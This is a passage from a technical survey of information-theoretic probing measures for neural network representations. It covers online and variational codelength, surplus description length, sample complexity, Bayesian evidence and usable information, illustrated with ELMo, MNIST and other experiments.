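| 101–200 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 201–400 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 401–800 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.01 | 8 |
| All | | 126 | | 308 |

The uniform codelength is 1,600 bits, so compression is 12.7 for A and 5.2 for B. The final probes are equally good and could both be 100% accurate. The 182-bit difference in codelength comes entirely from labels 101 to 800, where the probe on B was still learning.

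The online code has no explicit penalty for the size of the probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code depends on the learning algorithm instead. Voita and Titov still estimate how much of the code length is due to the probe, by subtracting the total loss of a probe trained on all the data. If that loss averages 0.01 bits per label in the example, the labels account for 16 bits on either layer, which leaves 110 bits for the probe on A and 292 for the probe on B.

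Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, report an experiment in which codelength separates models that held-out scores do not. They superimposed three handwritten digits as the red, green and blue channels of an image and used the red digit as the label. They trained small convolutional networks on 100,000 images, using the red channel alone, red and green, or all three. Performance on held-out images did not clearly favor any of these inputs. But the online code for the red channel alone was about 300 nats shorter than the codes for the other two inputs, because the irrelevant channels slowed learning over roughly the first 2,000 images. Averaged over all the labels, the difference is only 0.003 nats per label, which helps explain why it did not show up in the held-out scores.

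For simple statistical models with k parameters, Grünwald and Roos show that the Bayesian and online codelengths both equal the codelength of the labels under the best-fitting parameters, plus (k/2) log₂ n and a constant, though for the online code this holds only on average. The formula fails badly for probes. With 2.07 million weights and 950,028 labels, the (k/2) log₂ n term alone would be about 20 million bits, some 200 times the codelengths that Voita and Titov measured. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually meet none of the formula's assumptions, so theory does not guarantee that the variational and online codes will agree on a probing task.

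Blier and Ollivier found that online and variational codes gave very different description lengths on image classification. On the digits dataset MNIST, their best online code took 4.1 kbits (thousands of bits), and their best variational code took more than five times as much. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best online code took 45.3 kbits and the best variational code took 89.0 kbits.

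### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov computed both codes for part-of-speech tags on ELMo and for the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. Accuracy is in percent and codelength in kbits:

| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Variational: real | Variational: random | Online: real | Online: random |
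|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

The two codes agree much better here than they did for Blier and Ollivier. The online code is 6 to 17% longer in every case, and both codes rank the layers in the same order. Voita and Titov suspect that the poor variational results on images came from the method Blier and Ollivier used.

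At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 302 kbits to send and the real ones take 173. Part of this gap is inevitable, because any code must encode the random tag of each distinct word at least once. Voita and Titov describe the codes for random tags as at least twice as long as those for real tags. This is true at layers 1 and 2, but at layer 0 they are 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

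Layers 1 and 2 are harder to distinguish by accuracy, which differs by only 0.2 points on the real tags. The online code is 20% longer for layer 2, so description length favours layer 1, whereas selectivity favours layer 2. Selectivity measured in bits would also favour layer 2, because the random tags take 602 kbits more to encode than the real ones at layer 2 and 419 kbits more at layer 1. Unlike selectivity, the codelength of the real tags does not depend on how hard it is to memorise arbitrary ones.

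Voita and Titov repeated the experiment in ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Real tags had a shorter code than random tags in all ten, even at layer 0, where probes were usually more accurate on the random tags. On real tags, the online code ranged from 163 to 173 kbits for layer 0, from 87 to 96 for layer 1 and from 107 to 116 for layer 2, so the ranges do not overlap. The codelengths for random tags varied more. At layer 1 they rose from 477 to 790 kbits as the probe shrank, probably because small probes cannot easily memorise so many tags.

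Layer 1 also had higher accuracy than layer 2 on the real tags in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Codelength had a clearer advantage over accuracy across five random seeds, where the layers' order by accuracy changed with the seed but their codelengths stayed well separated.

The variational code also shows how small a probe each task needs. Voita and Titov started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training removed the rest:

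| Layer | Real tags: inputs and hidden units kept | Random tags: inputs and hidden units kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 1, this leaves about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe small enough to be selective, but here training determines the size. Size alone is a poor score for a layer. The probe for real tags is smallest at layer 0, with about 17,000 weights, but the codelength there is nearly twice that of layer 1. Layer 0 embeddings lack context, so they leave more uncertainty about the tag, which a larger probe cannot remove.

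### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov also computed both codes on seven tasks for ELMo and for their version of it with random upper layers. Besides part-of-speech tags, the probes predicted the type of a phrase (constituents), the grammatical relation between two words (dependencies), the type of a named entity, the role of a phrase in relation to a verb (semantic roles), whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and how two nouns are related in meaning (relations). Each cell gives the trained network first and the untrained one second, with codelengths in kbits:

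| Task and layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Part of speech, 2 | 97.5 / 95.7 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Constituents, 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Constituents, 2 | 85.1 / 77.6 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Dependencies, 1 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Dependencies, 2 | 92.8 / 90.4 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |
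| Entities, 1 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 |
| Entities, 2 | 95.3 / 93.6 | 30 / 34 | 26 / 35 |
| Semantic roles, 1 | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 |
| Semantic roles, 2 | 90.2 / 84.5 | 272 / 306 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference, 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference, 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
| Relations, 1 | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 |
| Relations, 2 | 77.0 / 68.9 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

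The online code is shorter for the trained network in all 14 comparisons, and the variational code is shorter in 13. The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is 56.8 kbits for the trained network and 54.3 kbits for the untrained one.

Accuracy is also higher for the trained network in all 14 comparisons, so codelength mainly changes how large the difference looks. For tagging, the task closest to the ceiling, the online code at layer 1 is 53% longer for the untrained network. The gap in accuracy looks much smaller, at 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, but it means that the untrained network's error rate is nearly twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%).

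Codelength is also almost the same for the two untrained layers on every task, as expected, whereas it usually differs between the trained layers.

Voita and Titov conclude that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task. The variational code supports this, but layer 2 has a slightly shorter online codelength on entities (26 kbits against 27) and relations (8.6 against 8.8), and its accuracy is also slightly higher on both. They also conclude from both codes that even random layers with context are better than the embedding layer. The online code for coreference is an exception, at 65 kbits for the random layers and 60 for the embeddings. A difference of a few percent in codelength is therefore not enough to rank two layers if the codes disagree.

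### What else affects codelength

The order of the examples affects the online code because the first blocks determine what the early probes learn. If a researcher sorts the data by topic, the early probes will do badly on topics they have not seen. Perez, Kiela and Cho therefore shuffle the data. They also report the mean and standard error over five random seeds because the initial weights and the randomness of training affect the result too.

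The choice of blocks can matter even more. Suppose the losses in the example with layers A and B depend only on the number of training labels. If the blocks end at 100, 400 and 1,600, the codelength rises from 126 to 142 bits for A and from 308 to 460 bits for B, because each probe encodes more labels before the next one replaces it. If the first block contains 800 labels, both layers take 808 bits and the measure cannot distinguish them. Codelength therefore has its own ceiling problem when every probe finishes learning within the first block.

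Voita and Titov avoid this by making the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the training set at each step. For the Penn Treebank tags, the first block has about 950 words and takes 5 kbits to encode. Their relations dataset has only 6,851 examples, so the first probe has to learn 19 classes from about seven examples.

Early probes can also be overconfident. Suppose a probe trained on 100 labels gets 90 of the next 100 right but always gives its prediction a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake adds about 10 bits, so the block takes about 100 bits, no better than the uniform code. With a stated confidence of 90%, the same predictions would take 47 bits. Blier and Ollivier describe a similar problem with large networks, which overfit the first blocks and then need a long time to make up for the extra bits. One of their CIFAR-10 networks beat the uniform code on new labels after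 1,000 images, but its total codelength did not fall below the uniform one until 5,000. Switching between several networks during transmission reduces the number of extra bits.

Other training details also have large effects on codelength. Bornschein and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence as new labels arrived, which shortened the code for CIFAR-10 from 32,400 to 31,800 nats. Normalising the weights in the convolutional layers shortened it to 26,400, and combining these changes with softened training labels shortened it to 23,300. The total reduction of 28% is larger than the 20% difference between ELMo's two upper layers, so codelengths from different training procedures are not comparable, even for the same data. Bornschein and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of computation, updating one network continuously while replaying old examples usually gave shorter codes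 than retraining from scratch at each block.

The length of the variational code can depend on the scale of a layer's activations because of the prior. If the activations are ten times smaller, a linear probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions. Under the normal prior in the earlier example, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode, but one with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 takes 72 bits. The layer would seem much worse although it contains the same information. Blier and Ollivier found that changing the width of their normal prior made little difference on images, but they were not comparing layers with different scales. Scale can also affect the online code, since a fixed learning rate and weight decay will suit some scales better than others. Rescaling all layers' activations to the same size before training removes this problem.

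### Bayesian evidence

The Bayesian codelength is the negative logarithm of the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, estimate the evidence directly and use it to score representations. The evidence is low if a probe is too simple to fit the labels. It is also low if the probe is so flexible that it could fit many other labellings just as well, because it then assigns little probability to the actual one.

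They approximate the average by fitting a normal distribution around the best weights θ*. For m weights, this gives

log p(y | h) ≈ log p(y | h, θ*) + log α(θ*) + (m/2) log 2π − ½ log |H|,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log[p(y | h, θ)α(θ)] at θ*. The determinant |H| is large when small changes in the weights would spoil the fit, and this lowers the evidence. Unlike the variational code, the approximation is not a guaranteed bound and can err in either direction.

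Voita and Titov use the same probe design for every layer they compare. Immer and colleagues instead choose the best probe for each representation from linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and adjust the weight decay to maximise the evidence. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior on the weights, so adjusting it fits the prior to each representation and should remove most of the dependence on activation scale.

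Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. This was an easier test than Voita and Titov's, which used an untrained ELMo, because Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for each example, so the vectors contained no information even about the word. Among the trained representations, the word-level fastText vectors had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense, and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. BERT was better for dependency labels in every language and for grammatical case in every language except Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText's use of word fragments, which suits a language that builds words from many small parts.

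The best probe for these word-level and dependency tasks was usually non-linear. Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech tags, for example, a linear probe on BERT with too little weight decay did much better on the training data than on new words. This is evidence against choosing linear probes simply because they seem safe.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that evidence reduces a representation and its probe to a single number, so it cannot be used to test competing explanations of why one representation makes a task easier. Codelength has the same limitation, although the block-by-block losses of the online code show when the probe learned.

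### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies use description length for reasons other than saturated accuracy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to phonological features because probes can score well on random labels or untrained networks. It reports compression so that languages with different sets of sounds can be compared. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. These reasons apply whether or not accuracy is saturated, so the studies' use of description length is not evidence that it can separate layers that accuracy cannot.

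Description length also appears in two papers on explaining language models' outputs, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, directly tested description length where probe accuracy is at its ceiling. They gave pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz to a small version of Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. Linear probes after each of the model's four decoder blocks and after its output layer had to decide whether a wave's frequency was above or below a threshold, in seven tasks with different thresholds and frequency ranges. They updated each probe continuously and scored it by space saving, which is 1 minus the ratio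 of the codelength to the uniform codelength.

Accuracy was almost perfect and space saving was close to 1 after all four blocks, so neither accuracy nor codelength separated the blocks. Both measures fell at the output layer, where accuracy averaged 95.7% and ranged from 86.1% to 99.5% over the seven tasks. Space saving followed much the same pattern.

The choice of score may have hidden some differences. Doubling the codelength can cut compression from 100 to 50 but lower space saving only from 0.99 to 0.98. A flat space-saving profile close to 1 therefore does not rule out large relative differences in how quickly the probes learned.

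Pagani and colleagues also trained probes on labels drawn at random for each example, and found that the code saved no bits. That result was almost certain, because Blier and Ollivier prove that for 1,600 random binary labels, the chance that any code can save more than 11 bits is less than one in a thousand. Like shuffling the labels on a yes/no task, this control can only catch mistakes.

Breaking accuracy down by frequency was more informative. The probes did worse near most of the thresholds and at isolated frequencies, including 32, 160 and 224 Hz. The model reads its input in pieces of 16 samples, and at multiples of 32 Hz successive pieces are identical, which probably explains many of these failures. Although the codes in the decoder blocks were short, the model's forecasts were stable and accurate only up to about 25 Hz, and they broke down completely above 130 Hz.

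## Learning curves and the cost of reaching a target loss

The length of an online code depends on how many labels there are to send, so two layers can compare differently on a small dataset than on a large one. Whitney and colleagues study this by plotting a probe's held-out log loss against the number of training examples, which they call the loss-data curve. If L(n) is the expected loss after training on n random examples, each of these measures is a point on the curve or an area next to it:

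| Measure | Place on the curve | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Height at the size of the dataset | L(n) |
| Mutual information | Height with unlimited data and an unrestricted probe, subtracted from the label entropy | H(Z) − L(∞) |
| Online codelength | Area under the curve up to n | L(1) + … + L(n) |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a target loss ε | Σ max(0, L(i) − ε) |
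| ε sample complexity | First n at which the curve reaches ε | smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε |

Whitney and colleagues introduced surplus description length and ε sample complexity, which depend on a target loss instead of the size of the dataset.

### Why rankings change with dataset size

The ranking of two representations changes when their learning curves cross. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which each input is a string of d random bits and the label is the parity of a fixed subset of them (whether the subset has an odd or even number of ones). One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw bits.

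A probe trained on the noisy copy is right with probability 1 − α from the start and never improves, while one trained on the raw bits can do little better than guess until it has seen about d examples. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and d independent equations identify the whole subset, so every later prediction is correct.

Suppose there are 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding the labels then takes 0.47 bits per label with the noisy copy, while with the raw bits it takes about 100 bits in total and none after that. Validation loss is lower with the noisy copy up to about 100 examples and lower with the raw bits from then on. Codelength is shorter with the raw bits only after about 213 examples, because it includes the bits used while learning the subset.

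Such reversals also occur with real models. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, tested linear probes on 169 image encoders trained without labels. Probes trained on all the labelled ImageNet images reached 76% accuracy on the SwAV encoder and 74% on MSN. With three images per class, accuracy was 37% on SwAV and 63% on MSN. Dubois and colleagues separate the error that would remain with unlimited probe data from the error due to a finite training set, and SwAV has less of the former than MSN but more of the latter.

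When accuracy is saturated, the curves often converge instead of crossing, and differ mainly in how quickly they get there.

### Computing the two measures

Layers A and B from the discussion of online codes illustrate the new measures. Both probes end with a loss of 0.01 bits per label. With a target of 0.05 bits, the probe on A reaches the target at 200 training labels and the probe on B at 800, so these are their ε sample complexities. The surplus description length, which counts only the part of each loss above 0.05 bits, is 100 bits for A and 260 for B, while the codelengths are 126 and 308. Further labels would lengthen both codes but leave the surplus unchanged.

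Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to the lowest achievable loss. This surplus is not always bounded, although they describe it that way. In simple statistical models, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n grows without limit, which produces the log n term in the codelength of such models. Setting the target slightly above the lowest achievable loss, as the second definition allows, keeps the surplus bounded.

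In practice, they estimate the curve at 10 to 20 training sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each size they train several probes with different random subsets and starting weights, and average the held-out losses. They treat the loss as constant between neighbouring sizes and add up the excess loss above the target. To estimate sample complexity, they find the interval where the loss crosses the target, which they can subdivide for more precision.

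If the loss is still above the target at the largest training size, only lower bounds are possible. The sample complexity is greater than that size, and the surplus is at least the area measured so far. To guard against sampling error, the formal version of the algorithm accepts an estimate only if the measured loss falls to half the target.

These estimates assume that loss never rises with more data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1* on a large collection of learning curves for tabular data. About 14% of the curves rose significantly somewhere or departed significantly from diminishing returns. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression, the usual linear probe, and 27.9% for networks with hidden layers. Only the rises matter here, so these figures overstate the problem. Error can peak when the number of training examples is close to the number of input dimensions. For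 a layer with 4,096 activations, such a peak would fall at around 4,000 examples, which is within the range of many probing datasets. A search that stops the first time the loss reaches the target would miss a later rise.

### Results on digits and part-of-speech tags

Whitney and colleagues first compared three representations of the MNIST digits: the last hidden layer of a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number code from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the target loss was 0.1 nats. Losses and codelengths are in nats:

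| Examples | Measure | CIFAR network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Validation loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Online codelength | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | Surplus description length | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| 60 | ε sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Validation loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Online codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
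| 31,936 | ε sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

The VAE has the lowest loss and the shortest code at 60 examples, but the CIFAR network has both at 31,936. At 60 examples, the new measures give only lower bounds because no probe has reached the target loss yet.

At 31,936 examples, second place also differs between validation loss and codelength. The pixels have the lower loss, but the VAE still has the slightly shorter code because its probe learned faster at the start. We can't rank the two by surplus because the VAE's value is only a lower bound. If the VAE's loss stayed at 0.13 nats, its surplus would exceed the pixels' surplus after roughly 4,400 more examples.

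The sample complexities are only as precise as the spacing between training sizes, each of which was about 1.57 times the previous one. A sample complexity of 3,395 therefore means that the loss crossed the target somewhere between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples.

The second experiment used part-of-speech tags on ELMo, with the probe and settings of Voita and Titov and again a target of 0.1 nats:

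| Words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Validation loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Online codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus description length | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 461 | ε sample complexity | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | Validation loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Online codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus description length | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
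| 474,838 | ε sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The embedding layer (layer 0) has the shortest code with 461 training words but by far the longest with 474,838, where layer 1 has the shortest. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same final loss, but layer 2's surplus is 2.6 times as large as layer 1's, and its probe needs about twice as many training words to reach the target loss.

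The size of this gap, a factor of 2.6, is uncertain. By definition, the surplus is at least the codelength minus n times the target, which is 5,165 nats for layer 1 and 17,985 for layer 2. Both published surpluses are below these minimums, probably because Whitney and colleagues computed the two measures from different sets of training sizes. Layer 1 is clearly ahead on both the published surpluses and the minimums. Neither layer's loss fell to half the target, so under the stricter rule both estimates would also become lower bounds.

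### Codelength and compression at the ceiling

Once a probe has finished learning, its codelength is roughly C + nℓ, where C is the one-off cost of learning and ℓ is the final loss per label. If ℓ is close to zero, the codelength levels off near C. The uniform codelength keeps growing, so compression,

n log₂ K / (C + nℓ),

at first grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Suppose another 100,000 labels arrive for layers A and B, and both probes continue to lose 0.01 bits on each:

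| Labels | A: codelength (bits) | A: compression | B: codelength (bits) | B: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 126 | 12.7 | 308 | 5.2 |
| 101,600 | 1,126 | 90 | 1,308 | 78 |

Compression ratios from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. B's compression on the larger dataset is 78, six times A's on the smaller one, even though A is easier to learn from at either size. The ratios for A and B also converge as the dataset grows, because both approach log₂ K / ℓ = 100. Compression can therefore saturate much as accuracy does, while the difference in codelength stays at 182 bits.

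The effect is large on MNIST, where the uniform code takes 2.30 nats per digit. Between 60 and 31,936 examples, compression relative to that code rises from 1.1 to 34 for the CIFAR network. For the pixels, it rises from 0.9, which is worse than the uniform code, to 14.7.

Comparisons between studies have the same problem. For ELMo's layer 1, Voita and Titov report a compression of 53 on 950,028 words, while Whitney and colleagues' codelength on half as many words corresponds to a compression of 34. Voita and Titov report 44 for layer 2, so a reader who mixed the two studies could wrongly rank layer 2 above layer 1. The training sizes at which each study retrained its probes may also explain part of the difference between 53 and 34.

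Even with a final loss of zero, codelength may keep growing, since it may contain a log n term like the one in simple statistical models. But this term only doubles between a thousand labels and a million, while the uniform codelength grows a thousandfold.

Surplus description length is most useful when the final loss is not close to zero. In the MNIST experiment, roughly three quarters of the CIFAR network's 2,165 nats came from labels sent after its probe had reached the target. These nats reflect the size of the dataset and the final loss more than the difficulty of learning. If the final losses are all close to zero, surplus description length subtracts little from the codelength, so the two measures rank the layers in much the same way on the same dataset.

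### Choosing the target loss

For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available data and using its validation loss as the target. For practical applications, the target should be whatever performance the system needs.

Mislabelled examples limit how low the target loss can be. If 1% of balanced yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, no probe can achieve an average loss below 0.056 nats.

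A target loss makes the result independent of dataset size once there is enough data, but the ranking can depend on the target. In the parity example, the noisy copy reaches a target of 0.5 bits almost immediately, while the raw bits need about 100 examples. At a target of 0.1 bits, the raw bits need just over 100 examples, and the noisy copy never reaches it. On MNIST, the VAE needs the fewest examples to reach 0.8 nats, but the CIFAR network needs the fewest to reach 0.1 nats. A researcher comparing saturated layers should therefore report several targets or the whole curve. A useful target has to be above the final loss of every layer but low enough that the probes haven't passed it at the smallest training size.

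Sample complexity is more sensitive to the target than the surplus is. Suppose a probe on a balanced two-class task starts at chance and its loss then falls as 20/n nats with n training examples. Lowering the target from 0.1 to 0.05 nats doubles the sample complexity from 200 to 400 examples, while the surplus rises only from about 38 to 52 nats. But sample complexity can also use an accuracy target. The number of examples a probe needs to reach 99% accuracy is easy to explain and can differ between layers that all end up at 99.8%.

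*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the final probe's test loss from the loss on each label, which removes the need to choose a target loss. The result can be computed on any dataset, and it approaches the surplus over the lowest achievable loss as the probe approaches that loss. But each representation has its own baseline, so a low value doesn't necessarily indicate a good representation. In the parity example, the excess is close to zero for the noisy copy and about 100 bits for the raw bits, even though only the raw bits allow perfect predictions. Random labels also give an excess of about zero. The measure is safer for comparing layers when their final losses are nearly equal, as they often are when accuracy is saturated.

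*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same kind of area, between a model's loss curve and its final loss, to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains. A large area there means the model had a lot to learn from the data, while for a probe it means the representation left a lot for the probe to learn.

### Dependence on the probe and its training data

The number of examples needed to reach a target loss still depends on the probe. On the raw bits of the parity example, a linear probe never gets below 1 bit per label if the subset contains at least two bits, because each bit on its own is unrelated to the label. A probe that can solve the equations can reach lower targets with only about 100 examples. Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks specify a standard probe and training procedure. In the MNIST experiment, they also rescaled every representation to zero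 mean and unit variance so that activation scale would not affect learning.

As a further remedy, they suggest combining several probes, which Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) do with an online code in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. Several probes, from linear ones to networks with up to seven hidden layers, each predict the next label. The code mixes their predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far, and allows for the best probe to change as the data accumulate. A simple probe can therefore get most of the weight early on and a larger one can get it later.

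Li and colleagues applied this method to image encoders on 19 tasks. A ResNet-50 trained with labels ranked third of six encoders by linear-probe accuracy, fifth by the accuracy of the best probe with hidden layers, and sixth by the combined codelength. Most of the differences between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant, so the example shows that the choice of probe can change a ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

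The training examples matter too. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. On the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes trained on data like the test data reached a ceiling of about 0.98 AUC for all three properties. Probes trained on synthetic data needed a median of 22 examples to achieve half of their eventual improvement for the first two properties, and 164 for following instructions.

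For any one kind of conversation, the probes needed only about 7 to 11 examples of that kind, regardless of the property. But examples of one kind of instruction-following helped much less with the others, so a mixed training set had to be several times larger. The number of examples a probe needs therefore depends on the variety of the data as well as the representation, so a comparison between layers should use the same examples for each layer.

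Checkervarty repeated the measurements on three smaller models. The probed model, the model that wrote the training data and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in the number of examples needed, while the property and the test set explained 42 to 45%. These experiments used one layer per model, so they do not show how much layers differ. But they suggest that differences between models may be small compared with those between properties, and that a researcher would need repeated draws of the training set to detect the differences between models.

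## Usable information

Usable information is the largest reduction in log loss that a given kind of probe, such as a linear one, could achieve by using a representation if it had unlimited training data. Unlike codelength and sample complexity, it doesn't depend on how much data the probe needs to learn a property. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an alternative to mutual information, which doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract.

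### Why mutual information cannot rank layers

The rule that computation cannot add information is known as the data processing inequality. If Z is the label and t is any function of the representation h, then

I(Z; t(h)) ≤ I(Z; h).

Each layer of a network is a function of the one before it, so the mutual information between the label and a whole layer cannot increase with depth. Mutual information therefore cannot show that a later layer is better than an earlier one.

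Pimentel and colleagues argue that encoding a sentence with BERT leaves the amount of information about any label exactly the same. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for words in two different contexts, which is plausible because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. An enormous lookup table could then recover the sentence from its vectors. Neither encoding nor decoding can add information, so the sentence and the vectors must have the same mutual information with any label. An ideal probe would therefore measure only how far a sentence determines its labels, which is a property of the language and not of BERT.

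The same argument applies to nearly useless representations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing each sentence with a unique integer. The integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do.

### Restricting the probe

Xu and colleagues start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. A predictor f takes the representation h and gives each label z a probability f[h](z). It must also produce probabilities when it receives no input. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in the family can approach:

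H_V(Z | h) = inf E[−log₂ f[h](z)],

where the infimum (inf) is over all f in V. The V-entropy H_V(Z) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If the predictors output normal distributions with a fixed width and a mean that is a linear function of h, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that linear regression explains.

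The family V must include predictors that ignore the input. If some predictor in V can output a given set of label probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those probabilities for every input. Linear probes with an offset meet this condition, because setting the weights to zero leaves only the offset. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero if the representation and the label are independent.

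Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a text encrypted with RSA using a known public key. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with a label such as the text's topic. But a practical language model can predict the topic only from the plain text. For such a model, decryption raises the usable information from almost zero to a substantial amount.

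A network layer can increase usable information without increasing mutual information. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers a and b, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they are equal. The mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit, but the best linear probe assigns each label a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer also computes the product ab, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is still 1 bit.

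### Estimating usable information from log loss

A researcher can estimate usable information by training two probes, one on the representations and one with no input, which learns only the label frequencies. The estimate is the difference between their held-out log losses. It tends to be too low, because a trained probe cannot on average have a lower loss than the best probe in its family.

Layers A and B from the codelength example both have 0.99 bits of usable information, although their codelengths differ greatly. Hewitt and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary for this reason.

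In practice, how hard the information is to learn still affects the estimate when data are scarce. Pimentel and colleagues' probes on multilingual BERT removed 97% of the entropy of part-of-speech tags in Czech, which had 1.17 million training words, but only 76% in Marathi, which had 2,997. The difference in training data could explain much of this gap, though the languages also differ in other ways.

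The estimate also falls if the probe overfits. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' estimates were similar for the first three passes through the training data and then declined. By the tenth pass, all four were at their lowest, although test accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

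Ethayarajh and colleagues see this sensitivity as useful for detecting overfitting, but it is a source of error when comparing layers. The true usable information depends only on the data and the family, so it cannot change during training. If probes overfit more on one layer than on another, or become overconfident, the estimates can differ even when the true values do not.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. One term in the bound depends on how well the family can fit random noise, and the other on the range of its log-probabilities. Both typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is therefore tighter for simple families and large datasets.

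The bound is still much too loose to help with saturated probes. With 10,000 examples and no predicted probability below 0.1%, the second term alone is 0.54 bits at 95% confidence. The bound also applies to an estimate that uses the same examples for training and evaluation. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, so this estimate of usable information could be a full bit even for random labels. Evaluating on held-out examples avoids that problem.

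### A Bayesian version for limited data

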